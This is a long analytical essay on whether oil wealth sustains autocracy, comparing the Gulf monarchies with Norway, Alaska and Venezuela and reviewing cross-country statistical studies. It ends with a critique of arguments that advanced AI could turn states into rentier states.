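The wider evidence on whether intervention by oil-rich states prevents democracy is mixed. Clarke lists ten countries with major uprisings in 2011 or 2019, and oil-rich states intervened against democratic change in nine. None of the nine became a lasting democracy, but neither did Algeria, where they stayed out. In Egypt, Gulf money helped new autocrats more than it had helped Hosni Mubarak. Saudi and Emirati support failed to save him, but a week after the army overthrew his elected successor in 2013, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Kuwait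 announced $12 billion in aid for the new government.

### Did Bahrain simply have too little to share?

A simpler explanation of the uprising is that Bahrain could not afford to keep the bargain. The Congressional Research Service lists the country's relative poverty among the causes of Shia unrest. Crabtree's *Housing Shortage Stands Out Among Bahrain's Woes* reports that 41 per cent of respondents to a Gallup survey in October 2010 had at times lacked the money for adequate shelter in the previous year, up from 24 per cent in March 2009. Gallup included Arab expatriates, so the figure for citizens alone may differ.

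Gengler's survey is also of limited use here because he finished it in June 2009, before most of the rise in housing problems could have happened. Unrest in Bahrain and Oman, two of the poorer Gulf monarchies, prompted the $20 billion fund. Kuwait is a partial exception, since protesters stormed its parliament building in 2011 despite the country's wealth.

Poverty probably made the uprising larger, but it does less to explain why Shia with comfortable incomes were as likely to protest as poor ones, or why the protesters asked for a constitutional monarchy. It also cannot explain the lack of Shia in the security forces, because the government had jobs there and was recruiting Sunnis from Yemen, Syria and Pakistan to fill them. With more oil money, the government could have built more houses in Shia villages, but it would still have had to decide whether to let Shia into the police.

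## Norway: democracy before oil

The Norwegian state earns more from oil and gas per head than the Saudi state does. In 2025 it took in about 664 billion kroner after costs, or more than $11,000 per resident, compared with about $8,000 per Saudi citizen. Yet Norwegians can vote out the government that spends the money, and they have done so several times since Norway found oil. The usual explanation is that the country was already a democracy by then.

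### Which came first

Phillips Petroleum struck oil at the Ekofisk field in the North Sea in late 1969. By then Norway already had a constitution, adopted in 1814, and a supreme court, dating from 1815. In 1884 the parliament, the Storting, forced the king to accept a government that had its support, and by 1913 both men and women could vote. The Labour Party, the trade union federation and the state income tax all dated from before 1900. In 1965 voters removed the Labour Party from government after it had ruled almost continuously since the war.

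In the Gulf, an oil company needed only the ruler's signature to get a concession. Kuwait's ruler signed one in 1934, Qatar's in 1935 and Abu Dhabi's in 1939, and the companies paid the rulers directly. Britain, which handled these territories' foreign relations, also dealt with the rulers personally. Kuwait's council of 1938 tried to take over the payments but failed.

| Country | Oil found | First national parliament with elected members |
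|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1969 | 1814 |
| Kuwait | 1938 | 1963 |
| Bahrain | 1932 | 1973 |
| UAE | 1958 (Abu Dhabi) | 2006 (half elected) |
| Saudi Arabia | 1938 | None |

Even the parliaments that appeared in the Gulf were insecure. Bahrain's emir dissolved the country's first parliament after less than two years, and Kuwait's emirs suspended theirs three times.

Whether democracy or oil came first could matter because oil money goes first to whoever already controls the state. A Gulf ruler could use his first payments to end his dependence on the merchants. No Norwegian politician had that option, because a minister who tried to divert the revenue would have faced courts, newspapers and an opposition trying to replace him. The government had claimed the seabed for the state in 1963, before anyone knew what was under it, and in 1972 the Storting voted unanimously to create a state oil company,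 Statoil.

### How the state collects the money

Norway takes most of the rent through taxes. An oil company that makes a profit of 100 pays the ordinary 22 per cent corporate tax, then a special tax of 71.8 per cent on the remaining 78. The special tax comes to 56, so the company keeps 22. Companies still invest on these terms, partly because they can deduct their costs at the same high rates.

The state also owns two-thirds of Equinor, formerly Statoil, and holds direct shares in many fields. The Norwegian Government's *Fiscal policy in 2026* estimated that petroleum taxes would bring in NOK 302.5 billion that year and other petroleum income, mainly from ownership, NOK 254.9 billion. After NOK 36 billion in costs, the state would have NOK 521 billion left.

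All of that net income goes into the Government Pension Fund Global, a sovereign wealth fund that invests only abroad. The fund was worth NOK 22,014 billion on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about $2.3 trillion by the conversion in Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026), or roughly $400,000 for each of Norway's about 5.6 million residents. The finance ministry sets the investment strategy and the central bank manages the money. The fund's annual return after inflation and costs averaged 4.3 per cent from 1998 to 2025, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures*.

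### The limit on withdrawals

Under a guideline adopted in 2001, the government should over time spend only the fund's expected real return. If it does, and the forecast is right, the fund keeps its purchasing power indefinitely, even after the oil runs out. The government first estimated this return at 4 per cent a year and lowered the estimate to 3 per cent from the 2018 budget.

The finance ministry expected the fund to be worth NOK 20,500 billion at the start of 2026, and 3 per cent of that is NOK 615 billion. The government proposed to spend NOK 579.4 billion that year, or 2.8 per cent, which is nearly NOK 36 billion less. It tries to stay below 3 per cent in normal years because it expects to go above it in bad ones. The ministry estimates that spending 2.7 per cent in normal times amounts to about 3 per cent in the long run.

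The NOK 579.4 billion figure excludes the effects of the business cycle and one-off receipts. The actual transfer planned for 2026 was lower, at NOK 452 billion, because a change in the timing of tax payments temporarily brought in extra revenue. Net oil income that year was NOK 521 billion, so the government was in effect spending about 87 per cent of it and saving the rest. Norway can look more frugal than it is because much of the fund's growth comes from investment returns, which accounted for about 80 per cent of its increase between the start of 2024 and the start of 2026.

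Large swings in the fund's value have a fairly small effect on the budget. In the third quarter of 2026 the fund lost NOK 670 billion, more than the government planned to withdraw in all of the following year. Under the three per cent guideline, that loss lowers annual spending by about NOK 20 billion, and the government can spread the adjustment over several years. A Gulf treasury that spends oil revenue as it arrives has no such protection unless it has its own savings.

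The guideline is a political commitment that a majority in the Storting could abandon. The law gives firmer protection, because money can leave the fund only by a vote of the Storting and only into the ordinary budget, where every party can see what it pays for. By contrast, the Saudi king can change his budget by decree, and the accounts of Kuwait's Future Generations Fund are secret by law.

The Storting uses its power over the money. The government's draft budget for 2027 would spend NOK 608.4 billion, or 2.7 per cent of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). But the Labour government lacked a majority and needed four other parties to pass it. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026) reported a deal in late November that added NOK 7.4 billion but left withdrawals at about 2.7 per cent. Norway's News in English's *Norway’s Greens secure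 new Arctic protection, and the government* (2026) reported that the Greens held out until 7 December, when they won new protection for the Arctic. Two of the four partner parties had also refused their support at first a year earlier, according to Norway's News in English's *Støre averted a budget ‘crisis’* (2025).

Kuwait's emir cited much the same kind of bargaining as a reason for closing his parliament. In Norway, any party that holds up a budget may be in government after the next election and have to write one itself, a prospect that members of Kuwait's Assembly never had.

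### Taxes in a country with $2 trillion

Norwegians get their share of the fund through public services rather than cheques, and they pay for most of those services themselves. The finance ministry's estimates for 2025 show how the state covered its spending outside the oil sector.

| Source of money, 2025 | NOK billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes from the mainland economy | 1,421 | 69% |
| Transfer from the fund | 488 | 24% |
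| Other income | 164 | 8% |
| **Total** | **2,073** | |

Taxes from the mainland economy, which excludes oil and shipping, came to about NOK 250,000 per resident. They include income tax, payroll tax and a value-added tax of 25 per cent on most goods. In the same year, Saudi taxes covered only 28 per cent of government spending. As in Saudi Arabia, some of the tax comes out of salaries that oil money helped to pay, but the share is smaller because most Norwegians work for private employers.

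Taxation may help explain why Norwegians follow the budget so closely. This is hard to test in Norway alone because Norwegians had both taxes and the vote long before they had oil. The fund's share of government spending is also rising, from 21.5 per cent in 2024 to an expected 26.8 per cent in 2026, on the adjusted measure. The 2027 draft budget cuts taxes on income and pensions, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Dette betyr statsbudsjettet for lommeboka* (2026). Sovereign wealth fund income counts as rent under Beblawi's definition, so Norway has a growing rentier component, though it does not yet predominate.

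In an OECD survey, Blöchliger says Norway's economic and social fundamentals support high living standards and low income inequality. This does not show how much of either is due to oil, because Sweden and Denmark also have both with little or no oil income.

### Producers and grabbers

In *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, Mehlum, Moene and Torvik give a more precise account of why oil might help Norway and harm another country. In their model, each entrepreneur chooses to be a producer, who runs a business, or a "grabber", who works full time to capture resource rents through influence or corruption. They measure the quality of a country's institutions by *λ*, a producer's share of the rents divided by a grabber's share. At *λ* = 0 the grabbers get all the rents, and at *λ* = 1 grabbing brings no advantage.

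Suppose a country has 100 entrepreneurs who can each earn 3 from production, its oil brings in 100, and *λ* is 0.4, so a lone grabber would get two and a half times a producer's share of the oil. If everyone produces, each gets 3 plus an equal share of the oil, for a total of 4. A lone grabber would get only 2.5, so nobody switches. If oil income then triples to 300, producers get 6 each, but a lone grabber would get 7.5. Some entrepreneurs now give up production, although the institutions have not changed.

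Everyone keeps producing only if *λ* is at least

*λ*\* = *R* / (*R* + *Nπ*)

where *R* is the resource rent, *N* the number of entrepreneurs and *π* what each earns from production when all of them produce. In the example, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.5 when the oil income triples. A country can have institutions good enough for a small windfall and not for a large one. In the model, total income can even fall after a windfall. Each entrepreneur who stops producing also stops buying from the others, which makes production less profitable for them and pushes more of them into grabbing.

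Mehlum and colleagues tested the idea on economic growth in 87 countries between 1965 and 1990. They scored institutions from 0 to 1, using ratings of the rule of law, bureaucratic quality, corruption, and the risk that a government would seize property or repudiate contracts. Their estimate of how resources affected annual growth was

−14.34 + 15.40 × (institutional quality)

per unit of resource exports as a share of the economy. With Venezuela's score of 0.56, an extra ten percentage points of resource exports would lower growth by about 0.6 points a year. With Norway's score of 0.96, they would make almost no difference. The harm disappears at a score of 0.93, which 15 of the 87 countries reached.

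This is useful evidence that institutions change the economic effects of resource wealth, but it explains much less about the politics of oil states. The outcome studied is economic growth, and the institutional score does not measure whether citizens can remove their rulers. Singapore, for example, scored higher (0.86) than India (0.58). The sample includes none of the six Gulf monarchies, and the figure for Norway's resource exports is from 1970, the year before it began producing oil. When Mehlum and colleagues excluded Africa, the key result kept its sign but was no longer statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

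The study also cannot establish whether weak institutions came before the oil. One version of the test uses a rule-of-law score from 1982, well after Norway found oil and decades after Venezuela did, so a low score could be partly a result of the oil if oil damages institutions. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006) discuss this possibility in *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* and describe a "double resource curse", in which resources make weak institutions weaker and so do more harm to the economy.

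### Alaska's dividend

Alaska had been an American state for nine years when companies found the Prudhoe Bay oilfield in 1968. A sale of drilling leases the next year raised $900 million, more than the entire state budget, and the state spent the money quickly. *From Oil Wells to Citizens' Wealth* (Kaznacheev, 2026) describes how Governor Jay Hammond then persuaded voters to amend the state constitution in 1976. The amendment created the Alaska Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar payments. The legislature cannot spend the fund's principal.

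Since 1982 Alaska has paid part of its fund's earnings to residents in equal cash dividends, usually once a year. Children and permanent residents who are not American citizens also qualify, whereas foreign workers in Abu Dhabi receive nothing comparable.

Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker, facing a large deficit, vetoed about half of that year's dividend money, and the state supreme court later ruled that he could. Under a rule introduced in 2018, about 5 per cent of the fund's average value goes to the state each year, and the legislature decides how much of it to pay out. The fund holds roughly $80 billion, so the state receives about $4 billion a year. The 2025 dividend was about $1,000, the lowest ever in real terms, and paying it to all of the roughly 740,000 Alaskans would cost $740 million. Less than a fifth of the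 money therefore reaches residents as cash, and most of the rest pays for public services.

Since 2016, Alaska's legislators have usually paid a smaller dividend than the old formula would have. This suggests that the local saying that touching the dividend is political suicide, which Kaznacheev repeats in writing for the small-government Cato Institute, is an exaggeration. Walker did become unpopular, though, and Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends. An equal cash payment makes a cut obvious, as Hertog's proposal for Kuwait assumes, but does not prevent one. Alaskans can punish the people who cut their dividend, which Kuwaitis who lose a benefit can no longer do.

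Alaska is also a problem for the theory that people who pay no tax don't demand a say in government. It has no state income tax and sends its residents money, yet it holds competitive elections. But Alaskans pay federal taxes, and federal courts protect their right to vote. A governor who tried to rule without the legislature would face opposition from the federal government.

### Venezuela

Venezuela held competitive elections for forty years while relying largely on oil, and then lost its democracy. It is the most troubling case for the view that elections alone can keep oil money under control.

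Venezuela is not a clear counterexample to the argument about order, though, because it had oil before it had lasting democracy. Its oil boom began in the 1920s under a dictator, Juan Vicente Gómez. Lasting democracy began only in 1958, just before the period covered by Ross's finding that no country with high oil and gas income had become democratic since 1960. Venezuela shows that an oil state can become a democracy, and that its democracy may still be insecure after four decades of elections.

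Hugo Chávez, a former army officer who had led a failed coup in 1992, won Venezuela's 1998 presidential election. His supporters wrote a new constitution in 1999 and enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 in 2004. After a strike at the state oil company in 2002 and 2003, he dismissed about 18,000 of its employees. From 2005 a new fund, Fonden, gave him oil money to spend outside the ordinary budget. The opposition won the legislature in 2015, under his successor, Nicolás Maduro. The supreme court then blocked the legislature's decisions, and in 2017 the government set up a rival assembly above it.

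Control over the oil money was an important part of this. Norway's government has to bargain with other parties every autumn for permission to spend from the fund, whereas Chávez gained money he could spend without such bargaining. He was able to gain it only because he had already won elections and weakened the courts. The political and financial changes reinforced each other, so it is difficult to say which did more damage.

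Economic decline probably helped bring Chávez to power. In the figures Mehlum and colleagues use, Venezuela's income per head fell by about a fifth between 1965 and 1990, while Norway's doubled. Venezuelan voters had good reason to reject the established parties. The economy shrank far more between 2014 and 2021, by more than 75 per cent, but that collapse began long after Chávez had taken over the courts and the oil company, so it cannot explain how he was able to take them over.

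### Income, size and neighbours

Before oil, Norway differed from the Gulf in wealth as well as in the date of its first parliament. In 1965, by the same figures, income per worker in Norway was within a tenth of the level in Britain and France. The Gulf sheikhdoms of the 1930s were poor, and the pearl trade that had supported them was collapsing. A richer population with its own jobs and savings is harder to buy off and better able to organise.

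Venezuela was about a third richer than Norway in 1965, but this does not rule out income as the explanation, because the source of a country's income may matter more than the amount. Much of Venezuela's income came from oil, while Norwegians lived on shipping, fishing, timber, manufacturing and hydroelectric power, mostly without needing the state's permission.

The size of the economy matters for a similar reason. Norway had nearly four million people when it found oil, while Kuwait had perhaps a hundred thousand when it began exporting, so Norway's oil arrived in a much larger economy. In the model of producers and grabbers, if production profits triple from 300 to 900 while the rent stays at 300, the quality of institutions needed to avoid the curse falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Norway could therefore have avoided the curse with much worse institutions than it had.

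Norway's closest neighbours were democracies, and its main allies in NATO had no reason to prefer a Norwegian autocrat. Gulf rulers had the protection of Britain, which wanted rulers who would reliably sign agreements, and later the support of fellow monarchs willing to send police. Norway also started its oil industry late enough to learn from other producers. Farouk al-Kasim, who helped shape its policy, was an Iraqi geologist who had worked in Iraq's oil industry before moving to Norway in 1968.

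Britain, the Netherlands, Canada and Australia were also democracies before their main oil or gas booms, and all four stayed democratic, which makes it less likely that Norway was just lucky. But they were also rich, with large economies outside oil, so they do little to separate the effect of early democracy from the effects of those advantages. Statistical comparisons of many countries can separate these effects somewhat better.

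Norway disproves the strongest version of the resource curse, the claim that large oil revenues inevitably destroy democracy. But it cannot show that the Gulf states would have become democracies if they had found oil later, or not at all. Jordan and Morocco have very little oil, and their kings still hold most of the power.

Norway's government still needs its taxpayers, so the country's experience can't show what happens when a democratic government no longer does. If the state withdrew 3 per cent of the oil fund each year, the fund would have to reach about NOK 72,000 billion, more than three times its present size, to pay for everything the state now spends outside the oil sector. Until then, any Norwegian government has to keep most adults in work and willing to pay tax, which gives those adults some leverage beyond their votes.

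## What comparisons across many countries show

Statistical studies compare Norway and the Gulf monarchies with more than a hundred other countries. Since about 1980, countries with a lot of oil have become democracies much less often than countries without it. Researchers disagree about whether oil is the reason and whether the pattern holds outside the Arabian Peninsula.

### Three different outcomes

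The claim that oil props up autocracy can mean at least three things. Oil might stop a country from becoming a democracy. It might help an autocratic regime, such as a dynasty or ruling party, last longer, even where the likely alternative is another autocracy. Or it might keep one particular ruler in office. One of these outcomes often occurs without the others.

| Event | New ruler | New regime | Democracy |
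|---|---|---|---|
| Oman, 1970 | Yes | No | No |
| Iran, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Indonesia, 1998–1999 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Mexico, another oil producer, changed presidents every six years while one party held power for seven decades. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, found that researchers use the name "political resource curse" for several of these outcomes, so studies that seem to support each other may be about different things.

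Herb (2017) explains in *Ontology and Methodology in the Study of the Resource Curse* that Benjamin Smith found rents make regimes more durable. Most oil exporters were already autocracies, so durability alone would keep them autocratic. If this fully explains why they remain autocratic, oil should help democracies survive too. Terry Lynn Karl credited oil with Venezuela's decades of fairly stable democracy before Chávez.

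Many of the studies below instead measure how democratic a country is on a numerical scale. They mostly use Polity, a dataset that rates how countries choose their chief executives and what limits those executives face. An association between oil and lower scores could mean that democracies collapsed, that autocracies became more autocratic, or that oil states stayed the same while other countries became more democratic.

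### Ross's first test

Ross's 2001 article, which separated the possible explanations for quiet citizens, also tested whether oil was linked to less democracy. It covered 113 states between 1971 and 1997, rated from 0 (autocracy) to 10 (democracy). Ross measured oil by fuel exports as a share of GDP and asked whether it predicted a country's rating five years later. The model controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, the country's earlier rating, and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich industrial countries.

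A country as dependent on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria scored about 1.5 points lower on democracy because of its oil. Exports of metals and ores had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products had none. This fits well with Beblawi's definition of a rentier state, which can cover copper exporters but usually not coffee exporters.

The evidence on how oil does this was weaker. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits were more democratic, and adding this tax share to the model cut the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent. Government consumption accounted for 7 per cent and military spending for 6 per cent, so most of the effect remained unexplained. The effect of taxes also faded within two or three years. The tax measure is awkward here because it includes taxes on profits, and so presumably some taxes on oil companies. Norway collects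 much of its rent through such taxes.

### How controlling for income can mislead

Ross's estimate of 1.5 points holds income constant, seemingly to account for the tendency of rich countries to be more democratic than poor ones. Because oil is part of what makes an oil state rich, this also excludes any effect oil has on democracy by raising income.

Suppose that countries without oil typically score 3 on the democracy scale when income is $2,000 per head, and 7 when it is $20,000. A country with an income of $2,000 and a score of 3 then discovers oil that adds $18,000 per head to its income, and its politics do not change. A study that controls for income will compare it with other countries at $20,000, so oil will appear to have lowered its score by four points, even though it would also have scored 3 without oil.

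The study in this example would correctly show that oil income had failed to bring the democracy that usually goes with such wealth. But "oil hinders democracy" suggests to most readers that oil had made the country less democratic, which would be wrong.

Ross recognized this and also calculated net effects that include the gain in income. In one example, a country of twenty million people with the sample's average income, $1,720 per head, begins exporting $10 billion of oil a year. By the model's coefficients, the oil itself lowers the country's democracy score by 0.78 points and the extra income raises it by 0.24, for a net loss of 0.54.

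For the big exporters, the net effect depends a lot on how rich they would have been without oil. Fuel exports were 46 per cent of Kuwait's economy in 1995. If the other 54 per cent would have existed anyway, the same coefficients imply that higher income offsets about 0.6 of the 1.5 points. But much of that 54 per cent came from shops, builders and offices that depended on oil money. If Kuwait would have had only a fifth of its actual income without oil, higher income offsets almost all of the 1.5 points, and the net effect nearly disappears.

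In a 2005 article, *No Representation without Taxation?*, Herb examined how rich the oil states would have been without oil. According to the abstract reproduced in Emirates Economist's *Does the rentier state stifle democracy?* (2005), he looked for both positive and negative effects of rent and did not find consistent support for a net negative effect. Any estimate of Kuwait's income without oil is a guess because nobody can observe it, but using actual income in the model is a worse guess.

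Herb also objects to measuring oil as a share of the economy, because the share reflects poverty as much as rent. Oil worth $500 per head makes up half the economy of a country that earns $500 per head from everything else, but only 5 per cent of one that earns $9,500. In Ross's data, Nigeria and Kuwait look almost equally rich in oil, at 45 and 46 per cent, although Kuwait had far more oil wealth per citizen. Poor countries are less likely to be democracies for many reasons besides oil, and researchers who use this measure can wrongly attribute the lack of democracy to oil. Many later studies therefore use oil income per head.

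### Comparing each country with itself

Oil states may also differ from other countries in ways that no list of control variables captures, such as their colonial history or the strength of their tribes. Researchers can address this by giving every country its own baseline, a technique known as country fixed effects. The Saudi baseline then accounts for anything permanent about Saudi Arabia, leaving only whether the country became more or less democratic as its oil income changed. When Ross tried this in 2001, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect, which he reported only in a footnote.

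Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo built a much larger study on this idea in 2011, with data going back to 1800. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2014) describes their work in detail but disputes its conclusion. Haber and Menaldo first plotted the histories of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to fall in 8 of them and rise in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. They then modeled 163 countries up to 2006 and found that higher oil income per head went with slightly more democracy. They concluded that there was no general resource curse and that resources might even be a blessing.

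A study of changes within countries deals well with permanent differences between them, but countries whose politics barely change have little influence on its results, even though they inspired the theory. Saudi Arabia and Qatar, for example, have been rich in oil and autocratic for almost as long as they have had oil revenue.

Andersen and Ross also object that the 53 histories include no comparison group. The average oil state became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratized much more. Without that comparison, a researcher cannot tell whether oil slowed democratization.

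### What changed in the 1970s

Andersen and Ross mainly reply that using two centuries of data obscures a change in the last few decades. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per head (in 2007 dollars) until 1918, and only four did in 1949, but 49 did by 2006. Even where there was oil, foreign companies initially kept much of the profit. One estimate the article cites puts governments' share at about half in the early 1960s and 98 per cent by 1974, after a wave of nationalisations and new contracts. A theory about what rulers do with rent therefore has little bearing on periods when they did not receive most of it.

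The simplest evidence for this is the rate at which countries became democracies, measured as the chance of a transition in any one year.

| Oil income per head | 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Below $100 | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| Above $100 | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| Below $500 | 1.66% | 3.51% |
| Above $500 | 1.90% | 0.74% |

Before 1980, oil made no detectable difference to the rate at which autocracies became democracies. Afterwards, the rate more than doubled in countries with little or no oil but fell slightly in the others. An autocracy with a 3.51 per cent chance each year has a 54 per cent chance of becoming a democracy within 22 years, while one with a 0.74 per cent chance each year has a 15 per cent chance. However, the 0.74 per cent figure, the last in the table, must come from very few transitions. If about 49 countries had passed even the lower threshold, that rate would mean no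 more than eight transitions in the whole period.

Andersen and Ross then used Haber and Menaldo's data and model, kept the separate baselines, and let the effect of oil change around 1980. The later effect was negative across several measures of oil and several time lags. Haber and Menaldo had also compared oil states with their neighbours. When Andersen and Ross repeated that comparison, the shift after 1980 was negative in all four versions and statistically significant in three.

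The average effect was small. An extra $2,618 of oil income per head lowered a country's score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years if the break came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a date that nobody knows exactly. By the article's estimate, oil explains about 4.5 per cent of the variation in democracy scores among authoritarian oil producers after 1984. Oil helps explain which autocracies last, but other factors account for most of a country's movement towards or away from democracy.

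Nationalisation is a plausible cause of the break, but Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove it. Oil prices jumped twice in the 1970s, which would have enriched governments even under the old contracts. A worldwide wave of democratisation in the 1980s and 1990s also put autocracies under pressure they had not faced in earlier decades. Oil might always have been able to protect rulers from such pressure, in which case the new pressure, rather than nationalisation, caused the break.

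In some of the models, more oil went with more democracy before 1980. Andersen and Ross suspect that democracy led to more oil production, because rich democracies invest more in finding and extracting oil. If this effect persists, it would make oil look better for democracy than it is.

O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, used several time-series methods and three measures of democracy, including ratings of civil liberties and political rights. They found no robust long-run effect of oil rent per head on any of the three measures.

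### Countries that were already democracies

An average across all countries may hide opposite results in different places, so Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, studied 12 countries one at a time. Their earlier working paper, *Oil discoveries and democracy*, describes these as countries with giant oil discoveries that peaked from the 1970s onwards. They compared each country with a weighted average of countries without such discoveries, choosing the weights so that the two had similar characteristics beforehand. Eibl and Hertog used a related method to study threats and welfare.

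In most of the 12, democracy eventually fell below the level of the comparison. Countries that were highly democratic before the discoveries were not harmed. This is better evidence for the usual explanation of Norway than Norway's own history, because each country has an explicit stand-in for what would have happened without the oil.

It still does not separate democracy from wealth, since most countries that were highly democratic in the 1970s were also rich. Ross's model seems to support wealth as the explanation, because it predicts that $10 billion of oil lowers the score of a country of twenty million people by 0.93 points if its income is $800 per head, but by only 0.16 if its income is $8,000. But much of that gap follows from how the equation is built, since $10 billion is a smaller share of a larger economy.

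Yu-Ming Liou and Paul Musgrave used a similar method on seven countries that became rentier states through the oil price rise of 1973. The price rise was a good event to study because, unlike exploration, it was hardly a choice these governments made about their own oilfields. Herb reports that Algeria developed as theories of the resource curse predict, while Ecuador and Nigeria fit them less well. Liou and Musgrave concluded that "similarly situated countries did not react similarly to the oil shock". Countries that were democratic before oil may therefore be safe from the resource curse, but it is much harder to predict what oil will do to countries that were not.

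### Is it only the Gulf?

Smith and Waldner accept that most published research supports a political resource curse, but they think the evidence is less solid than its volume suggests. The studies use incompatible definitions, much of the earliest work measured oil badly, and very few studies deal convincingly with the possibility that politics also affects oil.

Smith and Waldner also find that the political paths of oil producers since the early 1980s differ greatly by region. Latin American producers became democratic. Most African producers made some progress towards democracy, then stalled or slipped back. In South-East Asia, some became democracies while others remained firm dictatorships. Only the Middle East's oil producers stayed consistently autocratic. Smith and Waldner conclude that any oil curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They suggest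 that oil may even have helped some new democracies elsewhere survive.

Ross's 2001 results partly support them. When he controlled for whether a country was on the Arabian Peninsula, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60 per cent but remained statistically significant. Six of the eleven established oil producers that Andersen and Ross follow from 1960 lie on the Persian Gulf.

Smith and Waldner doubt the usual account even for the small Gulf monarchies, because of survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. Larger states absorbed many small principalities in the twentieth century, but oil gave outside powers a reason to keep Kuwait and its neighbours independent, as Britain did when it sent troops to Kuwait in 1961. A similar sheikhdom without oil might have been absorbed into a larger country, and the data would then be missing an autocracy that had no oil.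 When Smith and Waldner corrected for this, they no longer found evidence of a resource curse. If they are right, oil helped the ruling families keep power by preserving their states, rather than by persuading their subjects to stop wanting a vote.

It is hard to know whether the peninsula is special because of its history or because of the amount of money. Herb points out that rent of $30,000 per head probably affects politics differently from rent of $300, not just more strongly. Qatar, Kuwait and the UAE are clearly the richest rentier states per citizen, and Saudi Arabia and Oman are not far behind. High-rent countries outside the peninsula include two democracies, Norway and Trinidad, and three countries that are not democracies, Brunei, Libya and Equatorial Guinea. These five differ in almost everything else, so no statistical method can learn much from comparing them.

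### What is well supported

The firmest of these findings is that oil producers democratised more slowly than other countries after 1980. It appears in simple counts and in models that give each country its own baseline. Oil probably caused the difference in at least some countries, but the size of the effect and its reach beyond the Gulf are uncertain. Decent evidence also suggests that oil does little harm to democracy in countries that were already highly democratic when they found it. The claim that oil damages democracy everywhere and in every period is poorly supported.

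The studies are much less informative about individual rulers. Democracy scores and counts of transitions would not change much when Qaboos replaced his father, so studies that rely on them cannot establish whether oil keeps a particular person in power.

None of this research measures how willing a secure ruler is to share power. If an autocracy lasts, its ruler may have refused an elected parliament or may never have faced serious pressure to accept one. If it becomes a democracy, he may have agreed freely or run out of alternatives. The data do not distinguish between these possibilities. Eibl and Hertog come closest by comparing threatened rulers with unthreatened ones, but they counted schools and clinics, which a ruler can provide without giving up any power. A direct test would need rulers who had nothing to fear from their people, relatives, armies or foreign governments, and probably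 no ruler in these datasets was ever that secure.

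## The argument that AI would create rentier states

Some writers on AI think that almost any country could become a rentier state. Governments now depend on their people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and sufficiently capable AI could replace people in all three roles. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) names this prospect after the resource curse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about how governments could become less responsive to their citizens. Both cite oil states as evidence.

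### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine start from the claim that states and companies invest in people because people bring in money as workers and taxpayers, and because they can threaten the powerful by voting or, where they have no vote, by revolting. A government that relies on taxes gets richer when its citizens do, so it has reason to build schools, keep the courts fair and let people start businesses.

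Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, would remove the first reason. Companies would replace workers with cheaper AI, and governments would get their revenue from the companies that own or use it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government could then raise from taxes on labour, as a share of GDP:

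(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to capital, and *ε* measures how strongly taxable work responds to taxes. If *ε* is 0.5, the limit is 46 per cent of GDP when capital's share is 40 per cent, but falls below 10 per cent of GDP when capital's share is 90 per cent.

Drago and Laine argue that a government with no use for educated workers will have no reason to fund schools, even if parents still want human teachers for their children.

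AI would also weaken the second reason, because a government with good enough surveillance and autonomous weapons would not have to fear a revolt. Drago and Laine conclude that investment in people would then stop. They expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse. An oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries, and it has to plan for the day the oil runs out. AI could do those jobs, and it would keep improving instead of running out.

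The conclusion follows only if both reasons disappear. Oil largely removed the first, the tax motive, in the Gulf and in Equatorial Guinea, and the results ranged from generous welfare to plunder. Drago and Laine quote Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which shows this range. But they describe large safety nets in rentier states as occasional, although all six Gulf monarchies have them. They also rely on Eibl and Hertog's expectation that oil rulers neglect their people by default, which was an assumption that Eibl and Hertog didn't test. The oil states therefore give little support to the idea that losing the tax motive is enough to end welfare.

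### Mistakes about oil states

Irwin and colleagues badly misstate the record when they write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman "live in abject poverty". Oman had cut child deaths to 9 per thousand births by 2010, which would be very hard to do in a country where most people were destitute. In 2025, the Saudi government spent about $26 a day per citizen on pay, social benefits and subsidies. Some Saudis are poor despite that average, but it is hard to reconcile with abject poverty for most citizens. The claim is more plausible for Venezuela since its economic collapse.

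Their case for taxing AI early does not depend on this claim. A government that treats its citizens well today could still lose its reasons for doing so.

Drago and Laine make smaller mistakes in the chapter of *The Intelligence Curse* on rentier states. They list Norway among countries that get most of their earnings from resources, but then put oil at about 30 per cent of its state revenue. They also present the Democratic Republic of the Congo as a victim of the resource curse because it has $24 trillion of untapped minerals. Untapped minerals generate no rent, and by their own figure mining supplies only about a third of the government's revenue.

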